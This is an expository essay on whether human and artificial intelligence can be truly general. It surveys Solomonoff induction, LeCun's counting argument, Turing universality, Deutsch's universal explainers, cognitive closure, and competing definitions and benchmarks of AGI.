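The most general predictor in Yudkowsky's series is one that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In its simplest form, *Solomonoff induction* works like this:

1. List every program that prints a sequence of heads and tails. Give each a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.
2. Discard any program whose output disagrees with the tosses so far.
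3. Predict the next toss by a weighted vote among the programs that remain.

The sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT rules out a program that prints heads forever, but not one that prints HTT forever or one that prints HTT four times and then switches to tails. If the switch takes ten more bits to write, the program with the switch has about a thousandth of the other's weight, so the combined prediction strongly favours heads next.

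Ebtekar and colleagues derive a bound on the method's total loss in one line. Suppose a program 50 bits long prints the whole sequence. Its weight is 2^(−50), so the combined forecast gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−50). The total loss therefore never exceeds 50 bits, however many tosses there are. The same holds for any sequence that a program can print, with that program's length in place of 50. For example, someone who saw the binary digits of pi as heads and tails, without being told what they were, would probably take them for tosses of a fair coin, but Solomonoff induction would eventually predict nearly all of them.

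No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. No predictor that a computer can run has the same guarantee, either. Someone who knew how the predictor worked could write a program that printed tails whenever it gave heads at least a 50% chance, and heads otherwise. The predictor would never give the actual outcome more than a 50% chance, even though the sequence followed a definite rule.

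This is a better argument against universal intelligence than the no-free-lunch theorem, since it doesn't depend on averaging over sequences with no pattern. It also applies to the human brain, if a computer could in principle simulate it. But it shows only that every such predictor has a blind spot, not that the blind spot is large or that anyone would ever come across it.

### A million nerve fibres

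LeCun's argument relies on counting instead of averaging. He made it in a post on X during his dispute with Hassabis, and earlier in an interview that has an unofficial transcript (AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*). The same reasoning is behind the "tiny sliver" that Goldfeder and colleagues mention, though they leave out the numbers.

About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun simplifies by treating each as either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as telling whether a cat is in view, is then a function that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of on and off fibres.

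Two fibres can form 4 patterns. A function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^4, or 16, functions. Three fibres form 8 patterns and allow 256 functions. A million fibres form 2^1,000,000 patterns, which is about 10^301,030, and allow 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. LeCun's post gives the correct number of functions, but the interview transcript gives 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.

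The post compares this with what the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, could encode. Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses and each takes 32 bits to describe. The whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe, so at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains are possible. Even if each one computed a different function, together they would cover almost none of the possible functions, because the exponent for brains has 16 digits and the exponent for functions has 301,030. In the interview, LeCun concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized".

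The arithmetic is right, but a far larger memory would fail the same test. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each stored one bit, the memory would have 2^(10^80) possible states. That exponent has 81 digits, far fewer than 301,030.

A memory that can store any function of n fibres needs 2^n bits, one for the answer to each pattern. In this calculation, the brain has enough bits for 51 fibres and the universe has enough for 265. So a memory made of every atom in the universe could hold any way of sorting black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 dots into two groups, but not pictures of 17 by 17. Storing a billion bits in each atom would add only about 30 fibres.

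LeCun's argument therefore implies that no physical machine can be universal. It cannot show that people are specialised compared with anything else, because a worm, a person and a computer the size of a galaxy would all get almost the same score.

Nearly all the functions that the brain cannot learn also have no pattern. Describing one requires listing all 10^301,030 of its answers, and seeing some of them does not help predict the rest. A person who cannot learn such a function has therefore not missed a pattern that a better learner could find.

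### Patterns that people might miss

LeCun replies that people cannot imagine the tasks they are missing. In the AI Podcast interview, he compares those tasks to heat. A physicist can describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the information about where every molecule is and how it is moving. People treat the rest as random, but LeCun thinks it could have strong structure that we are "not wired to perceive".

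This possibility would matter much more than the patternless functions, because a different kind of mind could learn what we were missing. A counting argument cannot establish how many such patterns exist. People cannot sense radio waves either, but they worked out that radio waves should exist and then built instruments to detect them. So people may still be able to learn about a pattern that their senses miss. LeCun's argument requires a pattern that people could not find even with instruments but some other learner could.

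LeCun also offers a thought experiment that comes closer to showing real specialisation. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain. But neurons in the visual part connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because nearby points in a scene are usually related. After the operation, signals from nearby points would arrive far apart. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

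Nobody has done this, but he is probably right about the visual system. A computer could still find the pattern in the scrambled signals. Nearby points tend to have similar brightness, so it could work out which fibres came from neighbouring points by checking which ones were often active at the same time. The example is therefore a task that a more general learner could do but one part of the brain probably could not.

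A built-in assumption can make a learner slow in strange conditions or unable to learn in them at all, and Yudkowsky's coin illustrates the difference between these two kinds of specialisation. In the reply that MIRI published, he asks whether the part of the brain that controls movement is like the fixed 73% rule or like Laplace's rule after 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails. Both start by giving heads a 73% chance. If the coin really lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed rule never improves, but the estimate from Laplace's rule would fall to about 13% after 1,000 tosses and below 8% after 10,000.

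LeCun's scrambled nerve example suggests that the visual system has a fixed assumption about neighbouring points. But a person could use other abilities to study the scrambled signals, as a scientist studies data from a new instrument, though this would be a poor substitute for sight. The people who struggled with the disguised video game were mostly slow, and many finished it.

### Does our world favour simple patterns?

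Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet assumes that the real world is full of regularities. An electron, for example, has the same charge on the Moon as on Earth, so people could use what they already knew when they went there. He accepts that humans would stop functioning in a universe where the past was no guide to the future.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues looked for such regularities in machine-learning datasets. They argued in 2023 that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that short programs can describe their patterns, while almost all possible datasets cannot be compressed. They also found that neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. Networks designed for images could learn from tables of data unrelated to images, and language models gave simple sequences higher probabilities even before training.

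This is good evidence that a learner with one broad inductive bias can succeed at many kinds of problems. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. LeCun could say that Goldblum's team sampled only the part of the world that people can understand.

A preference for simplicity is also hard to justify by its past success. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning how to learn, where each past problem is one example and the next problem is an unseen case. If all series of problems count equally, success on the earlier ones is no reason to expect success on the next.

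Evolution alone can't supply the preference either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Every day the creatures are given a number, and only those that return the same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if every function was equally common at the start and the fourth day's number is new, only one survivor in 19 will get it right. Selection helps on new numbers only if simple functions, such as "return the same number", were more common from the beginning. They think this was probably true when life began, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

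### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the example with the numbers 0 to 18, the functions f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit all three observations. If the numbers wrap round after 18 like hours on a clock, f₁ sends 0 to 0 and f₂ sends 0 to 9. We think f₁ is simpler. But in a language with a single symbol for f₂, f₂ would have the shorter program, and f₁ would be written as "f₂ minus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)".

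In prediction, a bad choice of language adds only a fixed number of bits to the total loss, but that number can be large. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for sequences of any given length, one can choose a machine that makes Solomonoff induction start with almost any expectations.

The harm can be permanent for an agent that also has to act. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in 2015 for AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. On some reference machines, a very short program describes a world in which an agent that departs from one fixed routine never receives reward again. AIXI gives this world so much weight that it never tries anything else, so it never finds out that the danger is imaginary. Leike and Hutter concluded that scores on the measure are subjective.

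Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland respond by abandoning absolute simplicity. They instead prefer predictors that are *accessible* given the information the learner already has. For example, specifying *Hamlet* could require the full text, but the name is enough for someone who has memorised the play. A person's starting information includes what evolution built in, along with schooling, experience and culture. They prove that if Solomonoff induction can use all of a learner's information, another predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains further information about the data.

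Their result supports the argument that a learner who prefers accessible methods will do nearly as well as any method it could have used. It does not prove that the future will be orderly, but if the world turns out to have no pattern, the alternatives would have failed too. The proof allows unlimited computing time, so it describes an ideal learner and doesn't establish how close people come to one.

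### General over which tasks?

According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. Goldfeder and colleagues, who also use the theorem against definitions of AGI, extend this point to energy. They argue that a system that spends its energy on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many.

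Learning a wider range of tasks takes much more effort only when the tasks have little in common. Laplace's rule, for example, handles every possible bias of a coin by keeping totals of heads and tails, and needs no extra effort for each new coin. Human learning falls between tasks that share everything and tasks that share nothing. Research on transfer suggests that many skills need separate practice, but people use the same memory and reasoning to learn them.

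Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any claim that a system is general must specify a *task distribution*, meaning a list of tasks and how likely each one is to come up. He proves that the same system can be general on one distribution and not on another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and treats each as a distribution containing only that task.

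The proof is valid but establishes very little, since nobody would use a single task to test how general something is. The word "general" ordinarily implies a wide range of tasks. If one learner does at least as well as another on every task in a list, its average will also be at least as high, whatever the distribution over those tasks.

Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can make a general system stop being general, but his proof requires a larger change unless the system is already close to the failure rate that the definition permits. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5% of the time, and it currently never fails. The new distribution would have to give more than 5% of its weight to tasks that the system cannot do.

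His main point is still useful, and it applies to both sides. If "general" has no meaning without a range of tasks, neither does "specialised" or "narrow", which is Majumdar's word for the distribution that people are adapted to.

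## Can a person with pen and paper understand anything that can be understood?

Majumdar's point about task lists would matter much less if people could learn every task on every list, given enough time. Hassabis came close to claiming this in his reply to LeCun, reported by The Decoder, when he called brains approximate Turing machines that could in theory learn anything computable. Invoking Turing makes sense here because he modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper.

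### Turing's human computer

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a person could do by following rules, and reduced the job to its essentials:

- The person writes on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. One long strip of squares is enough.
- There is a limited number of different symbols. With infinitely many, some would look almost identical.
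- The person can take in only a few squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, but anyone can find out by ticking off the digits.
- What the person does next depends on the symbols in view and on their "state of mind". Only a limited number of these states matter, because a person who needs to keep track of more can write it down.
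- Each step is tiny. The person changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind.

In the machine, a tape replaces the paper and internal states replace the states of mind. Turing concluded that a machine could do any calculation that a person could do by rule. He admitted that the arguments for this were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The converse is more obvious, because anyone who can look up a symbol in a table and write down another can follow the rules of any Turing machine, including a universal one. With unlimited paper and time, a person can therefore carry out any computation.

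Turing also imagined someone who does one step of a calculation at a sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. A stranger could use the note to take over, so the work could go on long after the first person had died.

The limits psychologists have measured do not prevent any of this. Turing justified his design by noting that human memory is limited, and a person who can hold only about four things in mind can write the rest down.

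### How little it takes to be universal

In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with only 22 rules. A chimpanzee might be able to learn rules such as "if you see a circle and the red card is up, draw a square and move left". Nobody has tried this, but if it worked, the chimpanzee would be as universal as Einstein in Turing's sense, and it still wouldn't understand physics any better than before.

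So this kind of universality can't be what makes people better learners than other animals. Hassabis spoke of learning, which requires working out what to do, not just being able to run any program that someone supplies. A person could run a learning program by hand, and the symbols on the paper would gradually come to encode the right answers, whether or not the person had learned anything.

LeCun replied on X that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing-complete, but would be terribly inefficient at most problems. In his view, efficiency is what matters when time and memory are limited. He compared such a person to a two-layer neural network, which can approximate any function in theory but usually needs an impractical number of neurons.

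Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, say it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They have a point about a brain on its own, because its memory is finite, like a laptop's, but Turing's analysis concerns a person who can always get more paper.

### A billion steps

A computer that performs a billion simple steps a second finishes a billion-step calculation in one second. A person doing one step a second would need about 32 years without sleep, or 95 years at eight hours a day.

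Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that some differences in quantity are so large that they amount to differences in kind. One of his examples is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

*Computational complexity theory* studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about n² steps. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. The table assumes that a person does one step a second and a computer does a billion.

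| n | n² steps by hand | 2^n steps by hand | 2^n steps by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 15 minutes | 34 years | 1 second |
| 60 | 1 hour | 37 billion years | 37 years |
| 100 | 3 hours | 4 × 10^22 years | 40 trillion years |

The computer is always a billion times faster than a person. On the exponential problem, each added choice doubles the work, so the computer can handle only about 30 more choices than a person in the same time, because a billion is about 2^30.

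A person can therefore match a computer fairly easily by using one. The gap between what is computable and what any physical system could finish computing is far larger, and no tool can close it. LeCun has the stronger argument here, because a claim about "anything computable" covers a vast number of tasks that will never be completed and so tells us very little about human learning. What people have actually learned is much better evidence that they are general.

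### What a universal machine cannot do

A universal machine could not solve some problems even with unlimited time and paper. The best known is the *halting problem*, determining whether any given program will eventually stop. A method for solving it would be useful. For example, it could settle a conjecture that Christian Goldbach put to Leonhard Euler in 1742, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in turn and stop if it finds an exception, so the conjecture is true if the program never stops.

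To see why no program can solve every case, suppose that a program called Judge, given the text of any program, always correctly predicts whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. We can then write another program, Contrary, which runs Judge on whatever text it receives, then runs forever if Judge predicts stopping and stops if Judge predicts running forever. When we give Contrary its own text, Judge's prediction about Contrary is wrong either way, so Judge cannot exist. Turing proved a closely related result in 1936, that no machine can determine whether any given machine will ever print a particular symbol.

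A person who sticks to one method will also fail in some cases, but people can change their methods. Turing described a sequence of digits that no machine can compute in full, and remarked that any given number of its digits might still be calculable. Sooner or later, getting more of them would take "an essentially new method". The halting problem therefore does not identify any particular program for which people could never work out whether it halts.

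Other problems are computable but would take far too long to solve in practice. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string, and recovering the text from that string should be infeasible. Suppose someone picks 256 bits at random and publishes only their hash, computed with a function called SHA-256 that produces 256 bits. A computer could find the original bits by trying possibilities one by one, but this would take about 2^255 guesses on average. At a billion trillion guesses a second, roughly the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin-mining machines in 2025, the search would take about 2 × 10^48 years.

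Checking one guess is easy by comparison. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one of SHA-256's 64 rounds with pencil and paper in just under 17 minutes. Hashing a short message at that pace would take about 18 hours.

Nobody has proved that a hash function can't be reversed quickly. It could be if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. Whether that is true is the *P versus NP* question. Aaronson says essentially all complexity theorists assume it is false, and compares the alternative to a world in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

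A slip of paper with the 256 bits written on it would do better at this one task than every computer on Earth, which is a good reason not to expect a general intelligence to be the best at every task.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers goes well beyond saying that they can compute anything. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* runs roughly as follows:

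1. If another mind could understand something that people cannot, then people must lack either speed and memory or some special quality of mind.
2. Tools can make up for a lack of speed and memory, as pencils, paper and computers already do.
3. No other mind can perform kinds of computation that people cannot, because brains and computers are already universal.
4. If a barrier still remained, the world would not be explicable. Deutsch regards this as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.
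5. Therefore people can understand anything that can be understood.

In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity* for Physics Today, Barnum (2012) describes a good explanation in Deutsch's sense as one that is hard to change without spoiling it. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because it predicts that Australia will have summer while Greece has winter, and because changing it much would get the seasons wrong.

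### Do tools make up for speed and memory?

An eighty-year life has about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person working by hand at one step per second could never finish what a computer running a billion steps per second does in three seconds. But other people can carry on the work using the kind of notes Turing described. The finite supply of paper is not a serious objection to Deutsch either, because an explanation with more symbols than the universe could hold would be beyond every physical mind.

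But understanding cannot be handed over in the same way. A thousand clerks could complete a calculation by each performing one step and passing on a note, without any of them knowing what the calculation was about. To understand an explanation, a person has to see how its parts fit together, and people can consider only about four parts at once unless they learn to treat several as one. Deutsch's argument depends on every explanation being divisible into pieces small enough for this to work, and nobody knows whether that is true.

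In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof and why it works, but nobody grasps all the cases together. With the computer's help, people know that the theorem is true, but they lack the kind of understanding that a shorter proof might provide.

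### Is following rules the same as understanding?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce convincing answers without understanding the questions or the answers. Language models have made this scenario less far-fetched. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation per second could in principle do the same calculation by hand in about 6,300 years.

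Searle meant to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. This reply does not help Deutsch, whose claim is about people. If a person simulated a cleverer alien's brain on paper, the person might not understand some deep theory even if the simulated alien did.

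Deutsch thinks people understand the world by inventing and criticising explanations, and he does not count following rules as understanding. So universality in Turing's sense cannot establish his conclusion, because it guarantees only that people could carry out the alien's computations. He could reply that the simulated alien might teach the person the theory a little at a time. Perhaps it could, but a chimpanzee would learn little quantum theory from even the best physics teacher, and Deutsch needs some reason to think people would do better with the alien.

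### Running a program and discovering it

People also have to come up with explanations themselves. A thousand-bit program is short, but there are 2^1000 possible ones, far too many to try. When Aaronson revised his essay, he added the mathematician Gil Kalai's point that an efficient program for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, might exist but be impossible to find in a reasonable time. Likewise, people might be able to test and even understand a scientific theory if someone proposed it, yet never think of it.

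Scientists start with theories that seem plausible to them rather than searching at random. This works well if the truth resembles something they already know. But most of the students who failed to cure Duncker's imaginary tumour could have understood the solution if someone had explained it, and many already knew a story that would have led them to it.

Deutsch treats the ability to explain as all or nothing. He compares it to number systems, where a small change can suddenly let people write far more numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while the digits 0 to 9 are enough to write any whole number. But those digits cannot express the square root of 2 exactly. Similarly, a mind might be able to find every explanation of one kind and none of another.

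### The case for cognitive closure

Some philosophers, whom critics call the "new mysterians", think our brains put certain truths permanently out of reach. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) review the mysterians' arguments and then reject them in *The end of science?*.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument would apply equally to an alien or a computer. But Rogozhin's machine has a fixed structure of 22 rules, and with enough tape it can carry out every possible computation. A fixed structure therefore doesn't by itself show that a mind has limits of this kind. Fodor would need to show that thoughts differ from computations in this respect.

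The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they never will. He points out that a rat can learn to run many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. People have what he calls a "science-forming faculty", and he considers it a truism that a biological faculty has limits. Steven Pinker adds that our ancestors were under no selective pressure to evolve more brainpower than they needed to survive and reproduce.

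Colin McGinn, who introduced the term "cognitive closure" in 1989, thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, but that people cannot form the concept of that property. As Boudry and colleagues explain, he later suggested that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws that govern how the parts combine. We can explain why water flows by describing how its molecules move, but McGinn doubts that anyone could explain the taste of coffee by describing brain cells.

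McGinn's view answers Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural, because McGinn holds that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation, which a different kind of mind might be able to find. The world could then be explicable, though not by us. Deutsch can rule this out only by relying on the weakest step in his argument, the claim that if we can perform the same computations as another mind, we can understand whatever it understands.

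### Two kinds of limit

Boudry and colleagues think the mysterians confuse two kinds of failure. People might be unable to form an accurate theory of something, or they might have an accurate theory but be unable to picture what it describes.

The *tesseract*, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, illustrates the difference between working something out and visualising it. A line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, so a tesseract has 16. A cube moving in a fourth direction traces out a tesseract. The cube has 12 edges at the start and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces another edge, so the tesseract has 32 edges. Anyone can follow this, and mathematicians have worked out much more about tesseracts, but it is doubtful that anybody can visualise one as they can a cube.

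McGinn says that our heads spin when we think about how the brain produces consciousness. But quantum mechanics confuses physicists too, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Boudry and colleagues argue against the mysterians that if people are closed to quantum mechanics, then closure does not prevent a successful science, and if they are not, then confusion is poor evidence of closure.

The science writer John Horgan draws the opposite lesson from the same example in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He says that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, but Horgan asks whether this counts as an explanation if almost nobody else finds it convincing. Horgan exaggerates how isolated Deutsch is, since about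 15% of the physicists who answered a 2025 survey by Nature favoured this interpretation. Barnum argues more carefully that Deutsch should be less confident that quantum theory reveals many universes, because Deutsch also holds that our best theories may be false.

Quantum mechanics supports Deutsch if understanding only requires an accurate theory that people can use and extend, but it supports Horgan if understanding requires a picture that makes sense to us. Deutsch chose the second, harder standard because he thinks science should explain the world and not merely predict it.

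### Help from tools and other people

Boudry and colleagues think the mysterians use the wrong test, because they usually consider only what a single brain can do by itself. Just as instruments let people detect radio waves, mathematics and computers let climate scientists model the atmosphere, which nobody could do in their head. People can combine such tools in endless ways and use them to make new ones, so nobody can predict how much they will let people understand.

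People can also divide up the work of understanding. Daniel Dennett called this "distributed comprehension", and thought we assume that understanding must be in one person's head only because we admire lone geniuses. A 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors. Probably none of them understood every detail of the detectors, the software and the theory, but someone in the group understood each part.

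Each physicist understands one part and enough of the neighbouring parts to notice when something is wrong, whereas the thousand clerks passing notes would copy out a mistaken rule without question. But shared understanding supports a weaker claim than Deutsch's. Humanity could understand something that no individual does, and only if the subject can be divided into parts that individuals can grasp.

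Humans have come to understand curved space-time, though their brains have changed little in the past 40,000 years. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth at the start of that period and might have wrongly reported that humans would never understand it, because they had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. People reached such theories partly by building one analogy on another. Newton explained the orbits of planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system as a model of the atom.

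The story is a good reason to hesitate before declaring a subject closed. But it is a selected example, because a list of successes cannot include a theory that nobody will ever think of.

Boudry and colleagues also doubt that people would ever hit a sudden limit. They expect each advance to take more effort than the last, with none plainly the final one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found some signs of this in 2020, when they estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This may reflect the nature of chips more than the limits of human minds, since a cleverer species would also find the easy improvements first.

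### Could any evidence settle it?

Some versions of the mysterian view could be refuted. If scientists explained how the brain produces consciousness and other people could follow the explanation, McGinn would be wrong. Chomsky's claim that some mysteries exist would survive, because however many problems people solve, others may remain. Deutsch's claim can't be refuted either, because he can always say that people need more time.

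Boudry and colleagues say the mysterians should have to show that no possible combination of tools would help with a supposed mystery. They add that McGinn would have to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure that nobody can ever understand it. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims certainty. But someone who only suspects that there are limits does not have to prove it, and Deutsch cannot show that there will always be a combination of tools that works.

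Long failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that people can't solve it. In the nineteenth century, nobody could explain how the Sun had shone for as long as geologists thought it had, because nuclear reactions were unknown. Physicists had an explanation by the 1930s.

Uriah Kriegel argued that people who understand a problem must be able to understand what would count as its solution, so they must be able to understand the answer to any question they can ask. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against this argument. Kriegel's principle seems too strong. A child can wonder why the sky is blue years before she could understand the answer, and nothing about the question guarantees that she will ever be able to. Even if he were right, there could be questions people cannot ask.

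The most informative evidence would come from a mind that understood more than we do. Suppose an alien or a machine kept making correct predictions that no human could make, explained its theory to others of its kind, and spent decades trying to teach it to our best students with every tool available. If the students could check each prediction but never learned to make one themselves, Deutsch could still argue that they needed more time, but Rees's comparison with the chimpanzee would look much more convincing. If they did learn, the mysterians would have lost their best chance of finding an example of something humans can't understand.

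## What follows for the definition of AGI?

A machine that kept making discoveries our best students could not follow would count as generally intelligent by almost any standard. It is harder to classify a machine that beats most people at mathematics but forgets what someone told it yesterday. Whether it counts as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on what "general" means, and many definitions use humans as the standard.

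*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The OpenAI Charter (2018) instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activities have no clear price, and that a machine might be able to do a job that the law reserves for people.

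These definitions all compare machines with humans. They differ over whether a machine must already have certain skills or be able to learn them, and over which tasks and which people to use for the comparison.

### Measuring learning instead of skill

If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that we can't infer this about a machine, because its developers can build in the answers or give it unlimited practice. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always plays the move stored with the situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations, it would play very well and still be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat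 top players, but within days of its release to the public, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that practice does not reveal. It is 0 if the test only repeats the practice examples.
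- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system had before it started.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the system gains from practice, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a game with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The full formula averages over many tasks and weights each by how much the tester values it. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly because the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore offered the ARC puzzles as a practical test.

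In 2017 Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, but by 2019 he treated it as a matter of degree. He compared the mind with the body, which evolved on the African savanna but can also climb Everest and swim the Channel. He wrote that human bodies are general "only in a limited sense", since they would die almost anywhere else in the universe, and argued that the mind is general in the same limited sense.

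One of his examples is finding a route through a set of points on a map. People are very good at finding the shortest route when there are only a few points. When asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. This is better evidence of specialisation than chess, because the shortest-route and longest-route tasks use the same map and equally simple instructions. But anyone who hears the rule can follow it, so the example shows more about what people find natural than about what they can learn.

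Chollet concluded that universal intelligence is a "conceptually unsound" goal, and that researchers should aim for the human range of tasks and compare machines with people. Gurevich likes Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning but doubts that it covers everything we call intelligence. Chollet, who wanted a definition that researchers could use, does not claim that it does.

### How broad, and how good?

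Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, rate breadth and quality separately. Above level 0, which covers ordinary software with no AI, they have five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
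| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a machine's written English with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 overall, but at level 2 for writing short essays. They think level 2, "Competent AGI", best matches what most people mean by AGI.

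Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set a lower bar in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, also from 2023. They compared language models with ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that could run many kinds of program and is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In their view, later language models would be better, but the first ones were already general. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential, but they don't count a system as AGI if it can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong.

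The ENIAC comparison shows that a system can be broad without being good at anything. But if breadth alone is enough for AGI, then AGI arrived years ago, and the term no longer helps us predict what we can trust a machine to do.

The definition by Morris and colleagues has a different problem, because "most tasks" has no meaning until someone lists the tasks. Writing a sonnet and writing a limerick could count as one task or two, and listing more writing tasks would favour a language model. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also criticise Morris's team for treating breadth as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose several grades of generality instead.

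### Which human?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the classification behind most modern intelligence tests, and makes each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
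| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores no longer describe the best systems, but they show how uneven a machine's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which the researchers test by asking, for example, what happened in a film the user showed it last weekend.

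*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

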